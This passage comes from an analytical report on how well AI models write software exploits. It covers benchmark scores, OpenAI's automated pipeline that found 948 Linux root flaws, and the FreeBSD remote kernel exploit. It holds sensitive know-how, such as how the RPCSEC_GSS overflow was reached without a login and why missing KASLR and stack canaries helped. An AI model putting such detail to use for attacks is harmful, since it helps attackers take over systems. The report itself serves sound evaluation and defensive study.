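Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns, because a time limit penalises models that run on slow servers. In support, they cite an eightfold spread in the number of steps that models took within ExploitGym's two hours. Much of that spread arose because Opus 4.7, which took the fewest steps, usually gave up early, after 14 minutes on average. But the time limit probably still favoured GPT-5.5, which took about 5.4 steps per minute, over Mythos Preview, which took only 2.8.

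Results can also depend on whether a model must exploit the assigned flaw. If ExploitGym also counted exploits of other flaws, Mythos Preview would have 226 successes and GPT-5.5 would have 210, and Mythos Preview's lead would shrink from 31% to 8%.

Some low scores reflect how hard the model tried. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym, but it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable, and the researchers ran it at a lower effort setting. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, but these were at most 4% of the tasks, too few to explain either model's score.

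The safety filters that companies place around their models have a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues tested models through special access programmes that switch these filters off. When they turned OpenAI's standard filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters blocked every exploit attempt, 88% of them before the model had used any tools. The published scores therefore measure what the models can do without the filters, not what an ordinary customer could get from them with the same prompt.

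Changing the scaffold can affect results as much as switching to a new model, but the effect is inconsistent. In KEX-bench, Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 of the 25 Linux tasks with an example when it ran in Claude Code, but only 10 in another scaffold, OpenCode. On Windows, it solved five tasks in Claude Code and six in OpenCode. In ExploitBench, coaching raised the number of flaws on which GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside the sandbox from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8 with coaching, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

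Cheng and colleagues say that all models in ExploitGym had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. The file's effect is unknown. It is unlikely to account for Mythos Preview's tenfold lead over Opus 4.6, but it could account for some of its much smaller lead over GPT-5.5.

### Results for newer models

Pedhapati tested newer models in a smaller experiment on Chrome, using stages similar to ExploitBench's. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all of them at its highest setting, Ultra. At its Medium setting, it leaked addresses from outside the sandbox but couldn't read or write memory there. xAI's Grok 4.5 stalled at the same stage. Pedhapati stopped the Medium run after 430 million tokens, about a fifth of what the Ultra run used. Extra computing may therefore help GPT-5.6 Sol more than it seemed to help GPT-5.5, though one run per setting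 isn't enough to establish that.

Hacktron's *php2shell* compares newer models on a remote attack. The company gave five models the same working exploit for a pair of critical flaws in PHP, a language used by a large share of the world's websites. The models had to adapt it to an isolated copy of MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six. The other three were open models, which anyone can download and run without a company's filters. GLM 5.3 ran code on a local copy but failed against the remote target after more than 20 hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never completed the first step, which was to leak information about the target's memory.

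A company that works with OpenAI ran this test on a single target, and the models started with a finished exploit. The result still helps show who could mount such an attack, because adapting an exploit to a new target should be easier than writing one, and the open models failed to adapt it.

OpenAI reported that an upcoming model wrote 948 Linux root exploits. That figure counts exploits from a search through the kernel, so it can't be compared with success rates on a fixed set of tasks.

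## How well do models write exploits that turn an ordinary user into root?

On Linux, the strongest models now write these exploits often and cheaply. In October 2026, a system of AI agents at OpenAI gained root on a standard desktop installation through 948 different kernel flaws, for about $1,280 in model fees per flaw. There is much less evidence for other operating systems, and most of the Linux figures come from the companies that built the models.

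### From careless settings to kernel flaws

Andreas Happe, Aaron Kaplan and Jürgen Cito tested GPT-4 on Linux privilege escalation in 2023. They gave the model a limited account on virtual machines they had deliberately misconfigured. One machine might let an ordinary user run a powerful program as root, and another might store an administrator's password in a file that anyone could read. A model that finds such a misconfiguration can gain root with a few ordinary commands. The benchmark left out kernel flaws, so its scores can't be compared with results on kernel zero-days.

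By April 2026, Mythos Preview was attacking the kernel, and Anthropic says it exploited "subtle race conditions and KASLR-bypasses", which are among the reasons kernel exploits take people a long time to write. The chains of flaws described earlier are good evidence of original work, but we can't calculate a success rate from them because nobody knows how many of the flaws the model found could have led to root.

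A second experiment, on flaws that were already public, does give a success rate. The model picked 40 Linux flaws from Anthropic's list of 100 and tried to write a privilege escalation exploit for each. It could also use other flaws where one was not enough. Carlini and colleagues report that more than half of these attempts succeeded, which means at least 21 of the 40, and so at least 21 of the original 100. The rate out of 100 is a better guide to how many disclosed kernel flaws the model could turn into root, because the model had already dropped the 60 that looked unpromising.

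Even 21% is much higher than the same model's rate on ExploitGym, where it exploited 12 of 193 kernel flaws (6%), and only three with the standard protections on. Part of the gap is probably due to chaining (combining several flaws in one exploit), since ExploitGym assigned the model only one flaw per task. Published walkthroughs may also have helped with some of the 40. The rate would probably be lower on a hardened server, where the two exploits Anthropic's team described in detail would usually fail.

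### How OpenAI's pipeline worked

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes a far larger effort. The post calls the model only "our cyber model", but OpenAI launched it the next day as GPT-6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is meant to find and confirm flaws that an attacker could use, while staying within its assigned targets.

The mid-October run targeted the latest version of the Linux kernel, so every flaw it found was still in the newest code. The agents attacked a virtual machine running the stock desktop version of a widely used distribution. Infobae's *OpenAI gastó USD 1,2 millones en agentes de IA para hallar fallas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not weakened the machine. Different groups of agents handled different stages.

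| Stage | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scouting | Choose the parts of the kernel worth reading | 5,034 targets |
| Analysis | Look for flaws in each target | 2,308 candidates |
| Validation | Trigger each candidate on a test machine | 1,724 reproduced |
| Exploit writing | Turn the reproduced flaws into attacks | 1,169 root exploits and 291 information leaks |
| Grouping | Combine exploits that use the same flaw | 948 distinct flaws that give root |
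| Patch writing | Draft a fix for each of these flaws | 948 proposed patches |

The scouting stage saved a great deal of money. The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and the scouts selected only the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user's programs can reach. Enter.co's *OpenAI*, a news report on the run, puts the selection at about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the total. That is roughly 560 lines per target, few enough for an agent to study closely.

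The analysts took 12 hours to read these targets and reported almost one candidate flaw for every two targets, far more than people could check by hand. OpenAI's researchers say the difficulty had shifted from finding possible flaws to determining which were real, which let an attacker cross a security boundary, and which the kernel's maintainers should see first.

Triage agents therefore tried to trigger every candidate in an isolated virtual machine and recorded what happened. In 30 hours they reproduced 74.7% of the candidates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, only 3% of the candidates they failed to reproduce came from faulty analysis by the model. Many of the others could be real flaws that the agents had no way to trigger, for example because the virtual machine lacked a particular piece of hardware. Punto Informatico's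 *OpenAI trova 948 vulnerabilità in Linux con un nuovo modello AI* is therefore probably too harsh in calling all the unreproduced candidates false positives.

The next group of agents sorted the reproduced flaws by what an attacker could do with them. Punto Informatico reports that 1,238 seemed able to give an attacker root access and 313 to leak information. The agents then wrote exploits and tested them on machines with the distribution's normal protections enabled.

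For the patches, OpenAI gave the model the relevant source code and instructed it to run static checks (automatic checks that examine code without running it), follow the style of the surrounding code, and look for variants of the same mistake nearby. The resulting patches were proposals for the maintainers to assess. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* quotes OpenAI as saying that such patches can be correct and robust "with human expert-guided iteration", which is a more modest claim than the article's headline.

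At the end, a security researcher reviewed the exploit, the patch and the proposed severity rating before each report went to the maintainers. The scan and the manual analysis together took ten days, so headlines about flaws found "in hours" describe only the automated part.

### What the 948 flaws include

OpenAI grouped 1,169 working exploits into 948 vulnerabilities, its main figure. Grouping is necessary because two agents can reach the same faulty line by different routes and report it twice. It also involves judgement, because if programmers copied one mistake into five drivers, one person might count one flaw and another five. The maintainers could reach a somewhat different total as they work through the reports.

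ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) states the result as 948 exploited flaws out of 1,724 reproduced, which would be a success rate of 55%. But the first number excludes duplicates and the second may still contain them, since the grouping came later. Comparing the counts before grouping gives

1,169 ÷ 1,724 ≈ 68%

Both rates are many times the 11% that GPT-5.5, the best model on ExploitGym's kernel flaws, achieved in May. The scouts had chosen code that an ordinary user can reach, so the pipeline started with more promising flaws than a benchmark built partly from fuzzer reports. The model was also much stronger. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym as a whole, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview had scored 17% with some protections off. ETV Bharat doesn't say which protections or time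 limit applied to the newer scores, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Some of the 948 flaws were not zero-days by the time OpenAI finished. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that 588 were previously unknown. The other 360 match the 61 that maintainers had already patched plus the 299 under public discussion at the end of the run. Flaws that others also found are still a fair test of exploit writing, but they are weaker evidence that the model can discover what people miss. The overlap suggests that other researchers, with or without AI, were finding many of the same flaws at about the same time.

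It is also unclear how many of the exploits a person had checked when OpenAI announced the total. TechRadar says researchers reviewed all the exploits and patches before contacting the maintainers, but Infobae describes a review before each report. ETV Bharat says the company had disclosed 304 critical findings when it launched the model. If people review each flaw only just before reporting it, most of the 948 had been checked only automatically at that point. The automatic checks were stricter than in the early run, where a tenth of the claimed exploits had used the wrong flaw, but OpenAI hasn't published an error rate for the final run.

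OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. TechRadar thought the post read like "guerilla marketing" for a model the company had not yet named, and the launch a day later supports that reading. The maintainers' patches are independent evidence that at least some of the flaws are real. Readers have to trust OpenAI's claim that each flaw leads to root, because the company has withheld the technical details outsiders would need to repeat the attacks.

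### What an exploit cost in July and October

OpenAI had run the same testing system in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Enter.co, that run cost $513,690 and yielded 166 flaws that led to root. The October run cost $1,213,430. Both sums are API credits, the fees customers pay to use a model through its programming interface.

| Run | Flaws that gave root | API cost | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
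| July, GPT-5.6 Sol | 166 | $513,690 | $3,095 |
| October, GPT-6 Cyber | 948 | $1,213,430 | $1,280 |

The October run found 5.7 times as many flaws, but OpenAI also spent 2.4 times as much on it. The rest of the increase comes from a lower cost per flaw:

948 ÷ 166 ≈ 5.7 ≈ 2.36 (more spending) × 2.42 (more flaws per dollar)

So a little under half of the improvement, measured by these factors, could have come from a bigger budget alone. That estimate probably overstates the budget's effect, because a longer search normally runs out of easy flaws and finds fewer per dollar. Infobae points out that the October model was also tested on a kernel that developers had spent three more months strengthening. But new code brings new flaws, and OpenAI sets the price of both models, so a fall in cost per flaw may partly reflect its pricing. With only one run per model, the safest conclusion is that GPT-6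 Cyber is substantially better at this work than GPT-5.6 Sol, by a factor that is still unknown.

Earlier, in June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5-Cyber had written 24 Linux privilege escalation exploits. Without the cost of that effort, the increase from 24 to 166 is better evidence of a larger search than of more capable models.

The average cost also leaves out the work of the engineers who built the pipeline and the researchers who spent days reviewing its output. It does include failed attempts and patches as well as successful exploits, which makes it less misleading than the cost of one lucky run. Infobae reports that OpenAI considers its figures an upper limit, because better tools should make the process cheaper. That may be true of the API fees, but not of the project's total cost.

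An attacker who wants one way to become root could stop at the first success. As an illustration, suppose that exploits turn up at random at the average rate of the October run, one for every $1,280 spent. The chance of finding at least one after spending $5,000 would then be

1 − e^(−5,000/1,280) ≈ 98%

At July's rate of one new Linux privilege escalation per $3,095, the figure would be about 80%. This assumes the attacker has an equally good pipeline and the same model without the safety filters that stop ordinary customers from writing exploits.

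OpenAI also compared the cost of the run with prizes from hacking contests. For a Linux kernel privilege escalation, Pwn2Own has paid $20,000 and TyphoonPWN has paid $70,000. The company multiplied those amounts by 948 to get a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million, which is 16 to 55 times the cost of the run. No contest would pay for 948 such exploits, and the price would collapse if anyone offered that many for sale. A single prize is a more informative comparison, because it is roughly what it has taken to get one exploit from a skilled person. The run's cost per exploit was between 2% and 6% of that.

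### A kernel with less to attack

A desktop system is relatively exposed to attack because it has to support many kinds of hardware, file systems and network features, and each adds code that an ordinary user may be able to reach. A server with a minimal kernel exposes less, and an Android phone confines its apps in ways that a desktop doesn't. So although all three use kernels from the same project, the figure of 948 applies only to one common distribution in its default state.

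OpenAI also tested the pipeline on an adapted version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays researchers to break into a hardened Linux kernel with a reduced attack surface. According to Help Net Security, the agents produced 21 root exploits and 25 information leaks in 112 hours, using $32,936 in API credits.

That is about $1,570 per root exploit, only 23% more than on the desktop. The similar cost is more surprising than the smaller number of exploits, since OpenAI spent about 37 times as much on the desktop run. The similar cost suggests that hardening removes many openings but doesn't make the remaining ones much more expensive for this model to use. A longer run might show otherwise, because the agents could have found the easiest flaws first.

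In 2026, up to the time of OpenAI's report, Google's kernelCTF programme accepted 26 zero-day privilege escalation exploits from all its participants. OpenAI's agents produced 21 in less than five days. Google has confirmed the 26, but OpenAI's 21 worked on the company's own adapted copy of the target. OpenAI estimates that they would earn about $1.5 million if the programme accepted them, and on that basis it calls the pipeline "net profitable". The profit is hypothetical until Google accepts some of them.

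### Are the ten techniques new?

OpenAI says its agents used at least ten exploitation techniques that its researchers had never seen. A technique is a general way of turning one kind of partial control into another, and attackers can reuse it with many flaws. Return-oriented programming, for example, was once new and is now a standard part of exploit writers' training. A new technique can matter more than any single flaw, because attackers can still use it on other flaws after a patch fixes the first one.

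The researchers found the ten techniques in a sample of 166 exploits and showed the techniques to outside specialists in kernel exploitation, who didn't recognise them either. The July run produced exactly 166 root exploits, so the sample may have come from that run. If so, GPT-5.6 Sol invented the techniques, and nobody yet knows what the newer model has invented.

Enter.co reports that five of the ten are "data-only" techniques and that one involves type confusion. The emphasis on data-only techniques makes sense because control-flow integrity can't stop attacks that change only data. If models keep finding new ones, that defence will become somewhat less useful.

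The claim that the ten techniques are new is plausible but weak. Specialists can recognise a technique that someone has published or that they have used, but they can't rule out that a government agency or an exploit broker has used it secretly for years. "New" can also mean anything from a new principle to a familiar method applied to a kernel object that nobody had tried before, and the second is much more common in this field. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, which is defensible while so many of the flaws remain unfixed, but it means other researchers can't yet judge how new the techniques are.

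The claim of ten unfamiliar techniques among 166 exploits is consistent with what Lee and Brumley saw in V8, where models mostly did standard work but Mythos Preview once carried out a plan that experts had dismissed.

### Exploits written with human experts

OpenAI's pipeline kept people out of the exploit writing. Two other cases show what models contribute when experienced exploit writers stay involved.

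Calif, the company that had guided Claude to a FreeBSD exploit, used Mythos Preview in spring 2026 to attack macOS on Apple's M5 processor. The exploit takes an ordinary user to a root shell with Apple's memory tagging switched on, and it changes only data. By Calif's account, the model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types, and it helped throughout the exploit's development. The model had more difficulty with memory tagging, because the defence was new and there were few earlier attacks to learn from, so getting past it depended on the company's own experts. The team had a working exploit within a week of finding the flaws.

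That division of labour matters because memory tagging is one of the strongest defences against the kind of error that models find in large numbers. The exploit shows that a skilled team with a strong model can break into a system that uses tagging, but not that Mythos Preview could have got past the tagging on its own. OpenAI's results don't show that a model can do this either, since nobody has reported that its Linux test machines used tagging.

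The other case comes from STAR Labs, a security company in Singapore. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Helped Develop a Linux Exploit* reports that STAR Labs researcher Lee Jia Jie used AI to help find a flaw in the Linux kernel and to speed up work on an exploit. The flaw was a use-after-free that depends on a race condition, and the target was CentOS Stream 9, a distribution related to Red Hat Enterprise Linux, which many companies run on their servers.

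The exploit requires an account on the machine, access to user namespaces, and a kernel that includes two optional components that sort and handle network traffic. It also relies on return-oriented programming with fixed positions in the kernel's code, so it would need changes to work on a kernel built differently. Lee wrote that, compared with an earlier exploit, he "had a greater focus on completing and improving this exploit quickly".

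His remark suggests that a model can save a specialist time, a benefit that success rates don't measure. Lee could already write kernel exploits without AI, so the case provides almost no evidence of what a model can do alone. The time saved is hard to estimate because Linux Pro Magazine doesn't report how he would have fared without the model, and someone who sets out to work quickly might have been faster anyway.

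These cases also help interpret OpenAI's low cost per flaw. The agents needed no expert on Linux, where the source code is public and people have published exploits for many years, but a model of the previous generation still needed one on macOS with a new hardware defence. Experts may now help most where a defence is too recent for a model to have learned how others beat it.

### What an attacker still needs

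None of these exploits lets anyone into a machine from the internet. The attacker must first be able to run a program on it.

OpenAI's researchers still conclude that, for the near and medium term, defenders should treat a limited account on a system without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access for a well-resourced threat actor". "Well-resourced" is a reasonable qualifier because the attacker would need a model as capable as GPT-6 Cyber and the skill to build a pipeline around it.

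The condition about patches is harder to reconcile with the company's own results. Its agents attacked the latest kernel, and by Business Today's count 588 of the flaws were unknown at the time, so no update would have removed them. An attacker with the same tools in mid-October could also have gone from a limited account to root on a fully updated desktop of that kind. Prompt updates protect against attackers who wait for a flaw to become public, as most still do. To protect against an attacker who can find new flaws for $1,280 each, an administrator has to rely on keeping untrusted programs away from the shared kernel, for instance by running them in a separate virtual machine.

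## What did the FreeBSD file-server exploit show?

The FreeBSD exploit showed that a model could find an old flaw in an operating system's kernel and use it to gain root access over a network. People supplied the target and the tools but apparently none of the ideas. The exploit is much weaker evidence that models can attack well-defended systems, because two common protections were missing. An older model, guided by a person, also built exploits for the flaw three days after it became public. Critics have disputed most of Anthropic's account, including whether the attack works without a login and which model found the flaw.

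### From report to exploit

The mistake entered FreeBSD on 3 November 2008, in the first kernel version of RPCSEC_GSS, a protocol that lets a network service check who is sending it requests. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported it to the maintainers on 19 March 2026. In his email, which appears in Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, he wrote that he had found it with a language model, but had checked it himself and rerun the whole attack on a fresh machine. He was still only "like 99% sure", because it seemed that somebody would have caught such a simple error in 17 years.

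The maintainers replied the same day and released a patch six days later. The FreeBSD Project published its advisory on 26 March, crediting "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The security company Calif gave Claude the advisory on the morning of 29 March and had a root shell by five that afternoon. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, almost two weeks after the patch. The FreeBSD exploit was the only zero-day exploit by the model that Anthropic described in detail.

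Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell (CVE-2026-4747)* (2026) describes the FreeBSD exploit as, to the company's knowledge, the first remote kernel exploit "both discovered and exploited by an AI". That description combines the work of two groups, since Calif did not find the flaw. Calif's exploit was the first to be published, but Carlini had sent FreeBSD a working remote exploit ten days earlier.

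### An overflow in the login check

FreeBSD's NFS server can identify its users with Kerberos, a system in which a central server issues tickets that prove who someone is. An optional kernel module handles these requests and checks a signature on each one. The module copied part of the request onto the stack before checking the signature, and it accepted about four times as much data as the space there could hold. A request with a false signature could therefore still cause an overflow.

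Because the file server runs inside the kernel, hijacking it gives an attacker control of the whole machine at once. Mythos Preview's exploit made the kernel add the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for root login. The exploit that Calif published in detail instead made the kernel start a new root shell and connect it to the attacker's machine.

Carlini had set up his test server to let root log in remotely. On a server that forbids this, his attack would have needed a different final step. He told FreeBSD that the final step was his choice, and Calif's exploit of the same flaw shows that others are possible.

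Anthropic also sent FreeBSD a local exploit for the same flaw. It gives root access to a program running as "nobody", an account with almost no permissions. One programming error therefore allowed both remote takeover and local privilege escalation.

### What Mythos Preview did without help

Carlini and colleagues say that no human took part after the initial request. Carlini later gave a slightly different account in emails to the blog flyingpenguin, whose post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026) attacks Anthropic's claims. By that account, he had one scaffold for finding flaws and another for exploiting them, both set up for Linux. He built a FreeBSD environment, replaced Linux with FreeBSD in the first scaffold and started it. Mythos Preview found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. Carlini then made the same replacement in the second scaffold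 and pointed the model at the flaw, and the model wrote the exploit.

If this is right, a person stepped in between discovery and exploitation, so not quite everything followed from one prompt. But the step needed little expertise, because the model had already ranked the flaw and a simple script could have passed it on.

flyingpenguin goes further and argues that "the scaffold is the story", because people built it and chose the target. The emails are better evidence for the opposite view. If a scaffold made for Linux works on FreeBSD after someone swaps one system for the other, it can't contain much knowledge of how to attack FreeBSD.

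Mythos Preview had to solve two problems besides the overflow. Its attack was more than five times as long as one request could hold, so it split the attack across six requests. It also worked out how to reach the faulty code without logging in.

Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed this overflow after reading the source code, because they would have expected a stack canary to block it. Trying to exploit the overflow showed that the compiler had not added one.

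### What Calif and Opus 4.6 did

Calif's post calls the model only "Claude", but both flyingpenguin and Carlini et al. identify it as Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 started with much more information than Mythos Preview did and had a person to consult.

| | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 with Calif |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | FreeBSD's source code | The advisory, which described the flaw |
| Found the flaw | Yes | No |
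| Human input | A target, two scaffolds and a request | 44 prompts |
| Time | Several hours, including the search | About four working hours, spread over a day |
| Login needed on the target | None, according to Anthropic | Any valid Kerberos ticket |
| Length of the attack | 6 rounds | 15 rounds |

Each round uses up one of the file server's threads, so the six-round attack should also work on a single-processor machine, where Calif's attack would run out of threads.

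A longer version of Calif's post, by Ryan A. (2026), lists six problems that Claude solved. Claude built a test network with a vulnerable server and a working Kerberos service. It divided the attack into rounds and ended each one without crashing the server. It used a crash report to correct its estimate of the memory layout, and found a way to start an ordinary root shell from inside the kernel. Finally, it traced a crash to debugger settings left over from its own failed attempts.

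Claude wrote two exploits, and Calif says both "worked on the first try". This can only refer to the finished versions, since Ryan A. describes several earlier crashes.

Calif published all 44 prompts, so readers can judge how much the person contributed. The person never explained how to solve a technical problem. Some prompts show that the person didn't follow what Claude was doing, including two that asked why the test needed a Kerberos server. In others, the person steered the work by telling Claude that there was "no kaslr so it should be easy", setting the order of the stages, and rejecting shortcuts that a remote attacker couldn't use, such as placing a file on the target beforehand. The last 14 prompts are mostly about writing up, packaging and retesting the exploit.

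The fifteenth prompt, an instruction to read an earlier remote exploit and see how it obtained its root shell, may have helped Claude most. Ryan A. calls the move from kernel code to an ordinary program the deepest technical challenge of the project, and the earlier exploit gave Claude a worked example of it. That example probably came from an audit of FreeBSD that Calif had started the same month. The exploits from that audit get their root shells the same way, and an AI wrote them too. If the example was one of them, the idea may still have come from a model, but in a different session.

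A commenter in ishqdehlvi's Hacker News thread *Claude wrote a full FreeBSD remote kernel RCE with root shell* objected that the prompts show "a lot of nudging, interruptions and steering". Another was struck by how little human input was needed. Both descriptions are fair, since the person decided what counted as success and kept Claude working towards it, while Claude supplied nearly all the technique. A reader of Calif's post reported that Opus and Sonnet 4.6 had refused to write an exploit for this flaw, so other people may not have got the same help.

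### Does the attack need a login?

Carlini and colleagues say the flaw gives complete control to "an unauthenticated user anywhere on the internet". FreeBSD's advisory makes two conflicting statements, so it doesn't settle whether this is true.

Ryan A. writes that an attacker needs a valid Kerberos ticket, but any ordinary user's ticket will do. The server passes a request to the faulty code only if the request names a client the server already has on record. Claude met this condition by logging in properly.

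Mythos Preview found that an attacker could also get onto the server's list of clients by trying to log in and failing. The server created its record of a new client before it had finished checking who the client was, and it kept the record for a few minutes even if the check failed.

The attacker still had to give the record's identifier, which the server builds from values specific to that machine. If the server also offers version 4 of NFS, strangers can get enough information from it to work out these values with a few guesses about when the machine started. Otherwise, a remote attacker has to guess, and Carlini and colleagues put the number of possibilities at 2^32, or about four billion. At an illustrative 1,000 guesses per second, the search would take 25 days on average. In his email to FreeBSD, Carlini called the need to guess "somewhat mitigating".

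The FreeBSD developer who wrote the fix agreed with Anthropic. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the corrected code, markj (2026) says the flaw lets "an unauthenticated user" obtain remote code execution. This is the best independent evidence on the question, because the developer had to understand the faulty code to repair it. Calif's exploits used a login, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. They do show that the route without a login was easy to miss. The person prompting Claude asked twice why Kerberos was necessary, and the finished exploit still relied on it.

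The official severity score of 8.8 is based on an attacker who has an ordinary account. MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026), the flaw's entry in the public CVE list, attributes the score to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA also rated the technical impact as total, but judged that attackers could not automate the attack. The entry was last updated on 2 April, five days before Anthropic described the attack that needs no login, so CISA's analysts probably relied on the advisory and on Calif's exploit. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU124681 Stack-based buffer overflow in FreeBSD* (2026), an entry in a private database, lists the flaw as requiring no privileges.

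"Unauthenticated" therefore seems correct, and CISA's score is probably too low for a server that meets the other conditions. But Carlini and colleagues write that the flaw lets anyone gain root "on a machine running NFS", which is too broad because the attack requires the optional Kerberos module. Carlini described the module as "non-standard" in an email to FreeBSD, but Anthropic left this requirement out of its April account.

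### Was FreeBSD too easy a target?

FreeBSD 14 has no KASLR, and the overflowed buffer had no canary. A reader of Calif's post commented that exploiting such a flaw is equivalent to what people did in the 1990s. flyingpenguin points out that a modern Linux kernel would have had both protections.

Anthropic doesn't really dispute this. Carlini and colleagues call the exploit "relatively straightforward" and say the exploits they can discuss are the simplest ones. Mythos Preview also failed to exploit any of the remote flaws it found in Linux that spring, which suggests the missing protections mattered. Still, the target was the standard release of an operating system in real use, and Anthropic had not weakened its kernel. The result is good evidence about the danger to FreeBSD servers of this kind, but it can't be extended with much confidence to better-defended servers.

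flyingpenguin's main argument is that cheaper models could do the same work. The security company AISLE tested eight open models on the FreeBSD flaw in April, and all eight detected it. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens. flyingpenguin concludes that finding the flaw is a "commodity" skill.

That conclusion depends on how much code the models had to search. Recognising an error in a function that someone has already picked out is far easier than finding it among hundreds of files, and flyingpenguin doesn't say how much code AISLE's models received. One of AISLE's own results also shows that a model can detect a flaw without working out how to exploit it. Qwen3 32B recognised the overflow and rated its severity at 9.8, but its output stated that "No exploitation vector exists". Carlini told flyingpenguin that Anthropic's claim was about the exploit rather than the detection.

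The objection that an older model also wrote an exploit is stronger. flyingpenguin accuses Anthropic of not mentioning this, but Carlini and colleagues did mention it, and said that Opus 4.6 had needed human guidance. Opus 4.6's exploit also required a login, a difference neither side dwells on. So Opus 4.6 reproduced the overflow and the takeover, but it didn't discover the flaw or carry out the attack without credentials. Mythos Preview's ability to do both is a real advantage, though a smaller one than a reader of Anthropic's announcement might have assumed.

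### Had the model seen the flaw before?

flyingpenguin argues that Mythos Preview could have found the FreeBSD zero-day from memory, although zero-days are meant to rule out memorised answers. By its account, FreeBSD's code and a version maintained at MIT both descend from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. MIT fixed the error in its version in 2007, but FreeBSD imported the unfixed code a year later. flyingpenguin says that the model's training data contains MIT's fix, and that the discovery "was actually just retrieval".

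The shared history makes this objection somewhat plausible, because a very similar flaw and its fix had been public for almost two decades. Models like Mythos Preview are trained on large amounts of open-source code, so its training data quite likely included both. But flyingpenguin presents no evidence that Mythos Preview recalled or used the fix. A transcript of the run might settle the matter if it showed the model referring to MIT's code while reading FreeBSD's, but Anthropic's report doesn't include one.

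Even if the model recalled MIT's fix, it would still have had to find the same error in FreeBSD's code, which no one had reported in 17 years, so "retrieval" would be a poor description of what it did. Human researchers also look for old mistakes in related programs, and an attacker would benefit from a model that does this across thousands of projects. MIT's fix also doesn't explain the exploit, which depended on details of FreeBSD's kernel.

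### Which model found it?

FreeBSD's advisory and Anthropic's disclosure record both credit only "Claude". Anthropic had not yet announced Mythos Preview in March, so readers reasonably wondered whether Opus 4.6 had found the flaw. In an earlier version of its post, flyingpenguin argued that someone had found it "before Mythos" and that Anthropic later credited the new model.

Carlini corrected this in emails on 21 April, confirming that he had used Mythos Preview, and flyingpenguin revised its account. Anthropic's staff had been able to use the model since 24 February, so the dates fit, but the attribution still depends on an Anthropic employee's word.

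Anthropic described its exploit a week after Calif had published its own, but Anthropic's version almost certainly existed before Calif's became public. The better evidence is Calif's post of 31 March, which mentions another exploit by Claude, "privately shared with us", that added a login key in six rounds. That closely matches Anthropic's exploit. Anthropic's own record is weaker evidence. It dates the hash of the disclosure file to 20 March, but the published file contains a creation date of 14 May, so a hash of that exact file can't have existed in March.

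### Calif's search for more

The audit that Calif began in March was a harder task for Opus 4.6 because the model also had to find the flaws. According to Calif's *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (6 August 2026), a person asked Claude Code to look for remotely exploitable flaws in FreeBSD's network-facing code. More than 25 copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet read over 35 kernel source files, and Opus checked their results. The models reported 39 confirmed findings, and three of these became exploits that each give a root shell over the network without credentials.

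All three are in a module that turns a FreeBSD machine into a storage server. In the module's high-availability mode, two storage servers copy each other's state so that one can take over if the other fails. Each server accepts anything that connects to it as its partner, without requiring a login. The servers also send each other kernel memory addresses, which the kernel uses without checking them.

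The easiest exploit used a flaw that let an attacker read and write kernel memory directly over the network. Another flaw allowed only imprecise writes that damaged nearby memory, so its exploit used one such write to gain access to a cleaner method. The hardest exploit took the longest to build. It used a heap overflow, which required the attacker to arrange memory first. Here too, the lack of KASLR made the work easier.

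In one way, these results challenge Anthropic's claims more than Calif's work on CVE-2026-4747 does. If the example in the fifteenth prompt did come from this audit, Opus 4.6 had found a remote root flaw in FreeBSD and helped to exploit it by 29 March. But the storage module was an easier target than the file server, because its design gives access to anyone who can connect. Far fewer machines are exposed, too, because administrators have to turn on the high-availability mode, which only makes sense on a private link between two servers.

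For that reason, FreeBSD's maintainers documented the problem instead of redesigning the protocol. The developer Mark Johnston added a warning to the manual that "the HA protocol effectively permits remote code execution on the peer node". Calif considered this reasonable. The warning also confirms that the attack is possible in principle.

Calif's staff guided the AI with more than a single opening prompt. That prompt listed the kinds of code to examine, including storage targets, the category that contains the vulnerable module. They gave further prompts during the work on the exploits, and Calif published these with its write-ups so that readers could see how much the staff had steered the AI. The AI wrote the exploits and their descriptions, and Calif's staff tested the exploits and reported the flaws to FreeBSD.

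People had a larger role once Calif began working with FreeBSD's maintainers. By 28 May, according to Calif's *An AI audit of FreeBSD*, the company had reported 15 kernel flaws, including the three remote ones, five local privilege escalations and one escape from a virtual machine. The maintainers told Calif what to focus on. Because the small FreeBSD team had little time to read reports, Calif sent only flaws it considered high or critical in severity, and the maintainers sometimes lowered these ratings. Calif received free model usage from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives it some reason to present AI's contribution favourably, but it has published several of the exploits for others to test.

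One of the published privilege escalations shows why such testing matters. The mistake it relies on is in the source code of FreeBSD 14.3, 14.4 and 15.0, but Calif found that an attacker can exploit it only in 14.4.

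## Can a model take over a Linux server across a network?

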